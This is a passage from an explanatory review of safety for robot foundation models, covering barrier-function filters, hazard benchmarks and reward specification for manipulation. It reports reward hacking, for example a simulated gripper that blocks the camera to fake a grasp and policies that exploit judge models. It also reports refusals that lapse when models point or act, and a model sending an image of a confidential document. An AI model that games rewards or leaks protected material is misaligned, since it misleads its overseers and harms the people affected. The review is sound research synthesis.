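The constant $k$ determines how late the filter intervenes. With $k = 10$, the gripper keeps its full speed until $h$ is 4 centimetres, and must then brake five times as hard, at 4 m/s² instead of 0.8. If its motors cannot brake that hard, it will cross the boundary even though the formula is correct.

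If a hand approaches the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks even when the gripper stands still, so the condition becomes $u \le kh - 0.5$. At $h = 0.10$ metres and $k = 2$, the gripper must back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the gripper move forward at up to 0.2 m/s.

### VLSA, a filter built for VLA models

A barrier function needs positions and shapes, but a VLA model receives camera images and outputs commands. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter called AEGIS that allows a barrier function to be used with a VLA model without retraining the model.

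At the start, a vision-language model reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a set of 3D points. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses the points, and uses another ellipsoid to represent the gripper. The barrier function measures the distance between the two. At each control step, the filter solves the optimisation above and adjusts the command if necessary. This takes 0.356 of the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands a second.

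To test it, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO simulation benchmark with added obstacles. It has 16 tasks in 32 scenarios, with 50 episodes of each. These are the results when the robot could both move and rotate its gripper:

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

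Overall success rose along with safety, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can block the object it needs. Success on long tasks may have fallen because the filter, in steering around obstacles, can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The policy may then behave erratically, a problem that Hu and colleagues observed more generally. However, when the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised success on long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%, and collision-free episodes overall from 18.7% to 77.9%.

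Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical arm with two tasks. They report that it avoided obstacles that π0.5 alone hit, but they show the comparison in a video and give no success rates. The strong evidence for the filter therefore all comes from simulation.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose the objects they represent. The proof does not rule out collisions when either condition fails, and about 31% of the episodes in the table included a collision.

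The AEGIS paper attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception. The system sometimes identified the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place, or made it too small by discarding too many points. AEGIS removes the farthest 20% of points to reduce noise, which could remove the points representing a pan's handle. The size of the error also matters. If a filter with a 5-centimetre margin places a glass 6 centimetres too far away, it will let the gripper push 1 centimetre into the glass while $h$ still appears to be zero.

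A robot can still hit obstacles when it has their exact positions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports collisions in 17.2% of episodes, even with obstacle positions taken directly from the simulator. Its method checks the whole predicted path while flow matching is generating each chunk of actions, and corrects early actions to prevent later collisions. A filter that checks only the next action may intervene so late that the arm has to swerve or gets stuck.

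English and colleagues report 82.8% collision-free episodes and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. However, the AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues obtained using cameras, so some of the improvement may come from better information about obstacle positions rather than from looking ahead.

Information can also go out of date. AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of the episode, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured the effect of this by adding moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. They compared no filter, a stand-in for AEGIS that received the true obstacle position at the start, and their own filter, KNOWS, which tracks objects throughout. Averaged across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the collision rates were:

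| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

Keeping the position fixed worked well while the obstacle stayed still, but gave almost no protection once it moved. On a workstation with two large graphics cards, KNOWS takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. Li and colleagues point out that a correct safety decision can be useless if it takes too long to compute. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate because it simplifies the geometry and leaves out most of the arm, so an elbow can still hit something that the gripper avoids.

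KNOWS identifies the object the robot is reaching for from the VLA model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image most influence its output. It treats everything else it tracks as an obstacle. The gripper can therefore touch the plate it needs to pick up, but if the policy reaches for a guest's unfinished drink by mistake, the filter may classify the glass as the target and stop protecting it.

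A guarantee also covers only the hazards included in the constraint. A filter that measures only distance to objects would let a robot carry a full glass over a laptop, as long as the gripper stayed clear of the laptop. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) uses a language model to identify dangerous arrangements, such as liquids above electronics, and adds them to the barrier function. The control layer can then enforce these rules precisely, but it gives no protection against a hazard that the language model misses.

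### Safety outside the policy or inside it

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that robots need safety mechanisms outside the policy. Training can improve a model's usual behaviour, but it does not block a bad command before it reaches the motors. Serious accidents are also rare in training data, so the model has few chances to learn from them. An external guardrail can block a command however the model arrived at it, and engineers can test or update the guardrail without retraining the model.

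One design has monitors that assess risk and two gates that act on the results. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks each movement command before it reaches the motors, for example with a control barrier function. The separation matters because a collision filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is inappropriate, and a language model that can may be too slow to prevent a collision.

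Combining the gates takes some care. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. In their proposal, the monitors respond to the danger by enlarging the keep-out zone around the child, perhaps to 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it outside that zone, and otherwise rejects the plan or asks a person. The robot could then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away.

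The opposing view is that safety should be trained into the policy itself. A policy trained to behave safely can take account of the task and choose a safe route from the start, without relying on another component to correct a bad one. SafeVLA, for example, trains a VLA model with safety constraints. The erratic behaviour that Hu and colleagues saw after some corrections supports this view, because it shows that an external filter can put the policy in situations it was never trained to handle. A well-trained policy might also generalise to hazards that nobody listed, whereas a filter needs a description of the hazard.

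These arguments support using both better training and an external filter. Better training reduces how often the filter has to intervene, and the filter catches some of the remaining errors. Kim and colleagues make a good case that training alone is insufficient, but the collision rates above show that an external filter can also fail often. The method of English and colleagues is a middle option because it keeps an explicit constraint but applies it while the policy is still generating the movement.

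In practice, the weakest part of the modular argument is the guardrail's independence from the policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail with its own foundation model may have learned from much of the same data as the policy and may misidentify the same object. KNOWS is even less independent, because it relies on the policy's attention to choose which object to exclude from protection. A simple distance sensor is much less likely to share the policy's errors, but it cannot recognise dangerous objects such as knives.

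The decision gate may also be slow if it relies on a large model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits while the decision gate finishes its assessment. For the robot with the hot pan, this could mean moving slowly and keeping well away from the child until the system has decided whether to continue.

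## Recognising danger in context and acting on it

A robot pouring boiling water from a kettle makes the same movement whether a mug or a child's hand is under the spout. Barez (2026) uses this example in *AI robots can go rogue* to show why robot safety depends on context. The robot has to recognise the hand, know that the water would scald it, and stop pouring in time.

### Why a list of forbidden outputs is not enough

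Chatbot developers can forbid some outputs outright. Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous whoever reads them, so a filter can look for them in the text. A VLA model outputs numbers for the position of a wrist, and those numbers alone don't reveal whether the movement is dangerous. If $H(a,s)$ equals 1 when action $a$ causes harm in scene $s$, and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$H(a_{\text{pour}}, s_{\text{mug}}) = 0, \qquad H(a_{\text{pour}}, s_{\text{hand}}) = 1.$$

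A list of forbidden outputs depends only on $a$, so it gives the same result in both scenes. It either allows the robot to scald the child or prevents it from making tea.

Adding the scene to the list soon makes it unmanageable. With 20 actions, 100 household objects and 50 places or people to receive them, there are 100,000 combinations, and whether many of these are safe still depends on something else, such as whether the stove is on. A broad rule is shorter but forbids too much. "Never pour hot liquid near a person" would protect the child but also stop the robot from refilling a guest's cup.

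Chatbot safety also depends on context, since the same answer about drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis. Barez therefore overstates the contrast with robots by calling chatbot safety absolute. However, a person usually has to act on a chatbot's answer before it causes physical harm, while a robot can cause that harm directly.

### Rules generated from injury reports

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can judge this kind of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which is based on real-world scenes and hospital injury reports. Text and image generators turned this material into 500,000 situations with 3 million instructions.

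Sermanet and colleagues also generated robot constitutions, which are written rules that a model applies when deciding what a robot should do. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method for steering chatbots with written principles. The researchers produced the rules automatically from real-world data instead of relying on experts to think of every hazard. For example, a report of a child swallowing a relative's pills could lead to a rule about keeping medicine out of children's reach.

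With the best generated constitution, the model reached an alignment rate of 84.3%, which is broadly the share of its judgements that matched the reference answers. This was higher than with human-written constitutions or with no constitution. Sermanet and colleagues argue that constitutions are a good way to govern robots because people can read and edit them.

Even so, about one judgement in six was wrong. The benchmark deliberately concentrates on risky situations, so this figure isn't an accident rate, but it shows that a model can misapply a readable rule. Kim and colleagues count constitutions among the methods that build safety into the model, so their argument for an external guardrail applies to constitutions too.

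### ASIMOV-2.0: injuries, videos and physical limits

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) released a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they compared the company's Gemini models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results come from Gemini's own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped generate the test material, although human raters supplied the correct answers.

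The injury part contains 319 written scenarios based on records from American emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury and its severity. It then judges whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk. Finally, it estimates how severe the injury would be after the action.

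The three leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity after it. Always answering that the action had no effect would have scored 38%. The researchers removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed too much, so the test leaves out some of the hardest judgements.

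The video part has 287 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, generated with Google's Veo 3. In 94 of them, someone suffers a realistic injury, and the others show situations that a model might mistake for one. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less.

The models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. But even a half-second delay may be too long to prevent the injury. The models judged completed clips, whereas a robot has to act before it knows how the scene will end.

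The last part, on constraints, pairs each of 164 images with a rule about the robot's body or task. Under one rule, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for objects of 10 to 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The user then asks it to point to the objects it can handle. If any point falls on a forbidden object, the answer counts as a violation.

Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The leading models made the most errors on rules about the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, a robot with a simple clamp had to grasp an unbalanced object where it would not rotate out of the grip. All three leading models chose an unsafe place.

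A model could avoid every violation on this measure by pointing at nothing, so Jindal and colleagues checked pointing accuracy separately when they tried to improve the scores. They trained an earlier Gemini Robotics planning model on 200 examples of listing every object, marking each as allowed or forbidden, and only then pointing. They then used reinforcement learning that penalised violations. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of any they tested, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly. However, the training examples came from the same generation process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

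All the models in these comparisons date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The gap between small and large models may be harder to close, which matters because robots often need small models. GPT-5 mini was about 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying injuries.

### What Google DeepMind reports for Gemini Robotics 2

The July 2026 release of Gemini Robotics 2 came with a safety technical report and another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planning model that instructs the VLA model. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the robot's surroundings.

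Recognising danger in context and acting on it could matter more in a home than answering a multiple-choice question about injuries. A planner that can classify boiling water as dangerous still has to refuse a command to pour it when it detects a hand under the spout, or ask for clarification if it can't tell whether the object is a hand.

In the company's own tests, the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. Hansen and Xu also report that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. They don't say how often the model failed to detect someone, so readers can't judge whether people can rely on it.

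Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the ability of the company's earlier models to stop when people approach is part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### CORE: inferring rules while the robot moves

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) not only tested a model's judgement but connected it to a robot's controls. Their system, CORE, works out safety rules from camera images and enforces them without a map or a list of hazards. It is for robots that move around a building, and the paper includes no tests on handling objects.

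First, a vision-language model processes the scene and generates rules using four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. If there is a wet-floor sign, the model might mark the area around it as unsafe. If there is a row of traffic cones, the model might mark the space between them as unsafe, even though the robot could fit through. It also generates a short justification for its decision.

Next, CORE finds the named objects in the image and uses depth measurements to project the safe and unsafe areas onto a grid of the floor. Each grid square gets a score based on the number of safe and unsafe points observed there:

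$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

In the experiments, squares with a score of at least 0.5 counted as safe. A square with 12 safe points and 8 unsafe points would score 0.6, so the robot could enter it.

Finally, a control barrier function, the kind of filter described earlier, keeps the robot inside the safe area. Its settings are cautious, so a robot 1 metre from the edge can approach it at no more than 0.25 m/s.

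Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's usual controller directed it somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones. The other runs were harmless, so a good filter would let the robot continue.

| Method | Unsafe runs prevented | Safe runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Correct rules supplied by people | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
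| Rules written by a language model in advance | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The large difference between CORE and the rules written in advance is good evidence that looking at the scene matters. Without seeing the building, the language model could write only general rules, such as avoiding hazard signs. Obstacle avoidance prevented none of the unsafe runs because it does not recognise hazards such as a coned-off area.

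In a laboratory, CORE also worked on a physical Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. It prevented 13 of 15 unsafe runs and completed 13 of 15 safe ones. Most failures happened because it missed an object or put a rule in the wrong place.

The main limitation for work near people is speed. The vision-language model takes 4.1 seconds to analyse an image, and in simulation it sometimes recognised a hazard too late to stop the robot. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds, but its accuracy at identifying unsafe areas in a set of 100 images was 67%, compared with 85% for the larger model. Telling the larger model not to write out its reasoning saved 1.3 seconds, but it then recognised only 61% of safe areas, down from 91%.

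A slow robot can partly compensate for missed hazards by looking more than once. At 0.5 m/s, it takes 8 seconds to travel 4 metres, which is enough time for about two analyses. If each had an independent 85% chance of detecting a hazard, both would miss it only 2.25% of the time. In practice, the errors are related, because a sign that is hard to see in one image is probably hard to see in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this in a mathematical guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, but the guarantee depends on their estimate of how reliably the model detects hazards.

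The robot could also be slow to avoid a new spill, because the grid accumulates observations. A square with 100 safe points counts as safe until it has more than 100 unsafe ones. Ravichandran and colleagues leave changing environments for future work. Protecting a person's hand would be even harder, since it could move under a kettle and be scalded before CORE finished analysing one image.

### Naming a hazard without avoiding it

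CORE has a separate component that enforces the rules its vision-language model writes. A model that has to turn its own judgement into a safe response can fail even after recognising the danger. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, a robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the user asks it to point to permitted objects. The model correctly worked out that part of a climbing rope was glowing hot and had to be avoided, but then pointed to that part.

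The same problem appears in tests of whole plans. Li and colleagues report that many agents in the AGENTSAFE benchmark perceived hazards but did not plan safely around them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even agents with strong perception rejected almost none of the hazardous tasks. In another benchmark, SafeAgentBench, the most cautious agent using GPT-4 rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous household tasks. GPT-4 is an old model, so this figure is weak evidence about current planners.

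Both benchmarks include instructions that are dangerous from the start, which a planner could refuse, but household accidents often begin with an ordinary request. IS-Bench (2025) tests this harder case with 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) explains that IS-Bench's instructions sound neutral and that the dangers arise as the robot changes its surroundings. The robot has to deal with each danger and still finish the job.

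IS-Bench also checks that the robot takes precautions in the right order. Suppose a robot puts a towel beside a lit burner and then turns the burner off. The kitchen looks safe at the end, but the towel could have caught fire before the burner was off. A test of only the final state would miss this mistake.

The agents tested on IS-Bench showed little awareness of risks that developed during a task. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. This drop matters because people may switch off a safety feature that keeps the robot from doing its job.

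More capable planners are not necessarily safer. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate among the planning models, but 40.99% of its runs succeeded while breaking a safety rule. RoboBrain 2.0, a model designed for robots, had a higher safety rate than GPT-5.

Policies that control the robot's movements show the same pattern. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks but were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. These figures include physical violations as well as poor judgement, so they don't measure only how well a policy recognises danger in context.

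### Whether refusals survive in a robot

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Many robots use these models or their descendants, so it would be useful if the refusals carried over to physical actions.

One widely discussed case suggests that language models controlling robots may not recognise danger in context or act on it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. During a stress test, the researchers asked the models for an image of an open laptop showing a document clearly marked as confidential. Claude Opus 4.1 sent one. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but told the user where to find the laptop.

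Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with the same request in text, so their experiment doesn't establish that Claude protects secrets in text but reveals them when it controls a camera. They also suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. Claude described the screen in its message as showing what looked like an email inbox, which supports that explanation. It could have misperceived the screen rather than become less willing to protect secrets.

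*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison in a much larger experiment, but for models that mark a point or box on an image. It introduced 15,401 pairs of harmful requests, some based on ASIMOV-2.0. Each pair contained two versions of the same request, one for a written answer and one for a point or box. For example, a model might refuse to say which person in a photograph looks like a criminal but still mark one when asked to point.

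Across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for pointing than for writing, depending on the type of harm. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt did not close the gap. This matters for robots because some use where a model points to decide what to pick up. The experiment shows that refusals can fail with a new kind of output, but it did not test a robot's movements.

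*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests VLA models on pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement, but one is safe and the other is dangerous. For example, one task might be to put a power bank on a tray, and the other to put it on a stove. If a policy can do the safe task but avoids the dangerous one, a lack of skill probably isn't the only reason.

Chen and colleagues trained four VLA models on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, an effect the researchers call hazard amplification. This result doesn't prove that training removed an existing refusal. The early versions could hardly complete the safe tasks, so they may have avoided danger only because they lacked skill.

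Clumsiness can also make a trained model look safer than it is. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before irreversible harm in 61% of runs. For example, it might hold the power bank over the stove but then drop it in the wrong place.

Adding demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot begins a dangerous task and then returns to a safe position, made a large difference. Chen and colleagues mixed equal numbers of refusal and safe demonstrations and tested π0 again, including on a physical arm with harmless substitutes and a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

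| Test of π0 | Training data | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% |
| Simulation | Safe tasks and refusals | 36% | 4% |
| Physical arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Physical arm | Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

On the physical arm, the model trained only on safe tasks handed a dangerous object to the mannequin in 82% of trials, but never did so after refusal training. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were on tasks like this one, where the safe and dangerous versions look and sound similar. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned to recognise surface features of dangerous tasks. The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the results don't show how well the model would refuse tasks with unfamiliar dangers.

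A model trained for robotics can still refuse harmful requests in text. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in the data sheet for Gemini Robotics ER 2 that the model complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. But ER 2 writes plans and answers, so this doesn't show whether a VLA model's movements would follow the same restrictions. The evidence is strong that developers shouldn't assume refusals will carry over, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from robot training itself. A direct test would measure a model's refusals before robot training and then give it matching physical tasks afterwards, which none of these experiments does.

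### The case for several layers

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) argues that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account, partly because people can use prompts to manipulate AI-controlled robots into dangerous actions. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the proposal as clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes information about safety.

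The evidence is weakest for using written rules as the only defence. Constitutions improved models' judgements on the first ASIMOV benchmark, but in ASIMOV-2.0 models often broke rules that were in their instructions. Safety instructions also left a large gap in the pointing experiment by Shayegani and colleagues.

The evidence for safety checks is better. CORE prevented nearly all the unsafe runs in simulation, while obstacle avoidance prevented none. But a check still has to recognise the danger. In *HazardArena*, Chen and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model that could block the robot before a dangerous step. It identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a valuable ring. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe fire-related cases.

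Training on safety data produced the largest improvement on a physical robot, cutting dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%. Shayegani and colleagues also propose training on refusals that take the same form as the model's output. The result and the proposal both suggest that developers should teach a model to refuse through movements or points as well as words.

Combining refusal training with a separate danger check could help if they fail in different situations. Suppose refusal training leaves a 4% chance that the robot completes a dangerous task, and the check misses 23% of dangers, as it did on average in *HazardArena*. If the failures were independent, the robot would complete about 0.9% of dangerous tasks. For property hazards, the check caught nothing, so the figure would stay at 4%. Chen and colleagues tested the two methods separately, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

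Barez, a co-author of *Beyond alignment*, also wants some layers that work even when the AI is wrong. He suggests zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would prevent many collisions, including those caused by a model's misunderstanding, but like the distance-based filters described earlier, they don't take context into account. Using layers therefore makes sense, but the context-aware ones will still depend on models that sometimes misread the scene.

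## Specifying rewards for manipulation tasks

Developers also use vision-language models to score a robot's attempts while it learns, so if a model interprets a scene incorrectly, the robot can learn the wrong behavior. In reinforcement learning, a reward that leaves out something people care about may lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the stated reward without doing what its designers wanted.

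### When a cup counts as on the shelf

No ordinary robot sensor measures whether a cup is on a shelf, so software that scores the task "put the cup on the shelf" has to infer the outcome from other signals. The joint sensors show where the gripper is, and the gap between its fingers suggests whether it is holding anything, but the arm may block the camera's view of the cup. A simulator has the cup's exact position, but a designer still has to define which positions count as success.

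Suppose the designer counts a run as a success if the cup ends up within 3 centimetres of a point on the shelf. A robot can meet this condition by holding the cup there and never letting go. Requiring an open gripper fixes that, but the robot can still pass if it leaves the cup on its side or knocks a vase to the floor on the way. The designer also has to rule out spilling the tea and reaching across someone's face. People rarely mention such conditions because another person would take them for granted.

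A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn some of these conditions from the demonstrators' habits, but reinforcement learning also explores movements that no demonstrator would make and reinforces the ones that score well.

### Rewards written as code

A hand-shaped reward is a formula that computes a number at every step from measured positions, speeds and forces. Designers add partial credit because a robot that starts by moving at random will almost never get a cup onto a shelf, so it would learn very little if rewarded only for finishing the task.

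Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, use a typical distance formula to label simulated videos with progress. In simplified form, it is

$$y_t = (1-b)\,d_{\text{gripper, cup}} + b\,d_{\text{cup, shelf}}, \qquad v_t = \frac{y_0 - y_t}{y_0}.$$

Each $d$ is a distance at step $t$, $b$ sets the balance between the two distances, $y_0$ is the starting value of $y$, and $v_t$ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

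Let $b = 0.5$, with the gripper 40 centimetres from the cup and the cup 60 centimetres from its place on the shelf. Then $y$ starts at 50 and falls to 30 when the gripper reaches the cup, which counts as 40% progress. Suppose the designer gives a reward of $v_t$ at every step and ends the run once the cup is in place. A robot that takes 40 steps to reach the cup and 60 to shelve it collects about 50 points, while one that reaches the cup just as quickly but then holds it still until a 200-step limit collects about 72.

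Rewarding only changes in progress closes this loophole, because holding the cup still then earns 0.4 in total and finishing earns 1. It still doesn't penalize spilling tea or breaking vases. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe hand-crafted rewards as complex and brittle, and note that people tune them through extensive trial and error.

A language model can write the reward formula instead. In Eureka, a method that researchers at NVIDIA and several universities published in 2023, the model receives a task description and the simulator's source code and returns a reward program. The system trains a policy on each candidate program and reports the results to the model, which writes a better version. This saves labour, but the program reads the same variables as a hand-written one and can have the same loopholes. Someone also still has to define a separate measure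 of success, which the system uses to choose between candidates.

### Rewards learned from people's judgements

Developers can use a success classifier instead of writing a reward formula. They train it on images or clips that people have labelled as successes or failures, and it outputs a verdict or a probability of success for each new attempt. A policy can exploit the classifier by producing scenes that resemble the successes but never appeared among the failures, such as a cup held in front of a shelf so that the cup appears to stand on the shelf.

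*VLAW* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model too often labeled failed attempts as successes when asked for a yes-or-no answer. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. But a stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, and it does not catch failures for which the model still gives "yes" a high probability.

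Comparisons are often easier for people than scores. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, a person watches two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one. A network then learns a reward that explains these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

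$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the rewards for two options total 3 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the person's choices, while reinforcement learning trains the policy on the same rewards.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

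The same post describes the best-known case of reward hacking in robot manipulation. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat image, so they rewarded what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

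People keep comparing clips as the robot learns, so they can correct such errors if they notice them. However, they review only about 0.1% of its behaviour, according to DeepMind (2017), and the learned reward scores the rest. A vision-language model can make more comparisons than a person, but *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that its hallucinations add to errors in the learned reward, and that these errors carry over into the policy.

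### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can also judge an attempt directly. It takes the instruction and a video, and outputs a verdict, a score or an estimate of progress. Developers can use the same model for many tasks without writing a new reward for each.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. On assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no judge scored above 60%. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene raised the best judge's score by only 2.3 percentage points.

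In one recording, a robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed on them. In one camera view, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper, while two other views showed them still on the table. The model Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and judged the attempt a success. The evaluators in 2017 made a similar mistake with a less informative view. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed that Gemma often judged unclear attempts successful, though they only informally examined a small share of its errors. This bias would be particularly harmful in reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to repeat a failure that earns a reward.

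The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed judge models the same video with different versions of the same instruction. When the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to 30% of the videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so for 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16%.

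RoboReward-4B, a small model that Lee and colleagues trained to score robot videos, contradicted itself on only 9%. This comparison favours RoboReward-4B, because Jeung and colleagues took their videos from the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built alongside the model's training data. On the more varied recordings in *FailBench*, the larger RoboReward-8B scored 62%, while the general model it was built from scored 67.5%.

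Even an imperfect judge can be useful for training. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a physical arm with three sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

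Judges are easier to exploit when the robot starts from scratch. Schroeder and colleagues started robots with random policies on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation, and used only a judge's progress estimates as the reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. Most of the failures with these judges were reward hacking, in which the judge's progress estimates were high but the robot had achieved little.

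Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, SOLE-R1, led to 50% success on 24 tasks. It failed more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. A version trained only on expert demonstrations was easier to exploit because it gave too much credit to scenes that only looked close to the goal. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1 in unfamiliar conditions. None of these studies tested the newest general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may judge videos better.

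### Rising success can hide reward hacking

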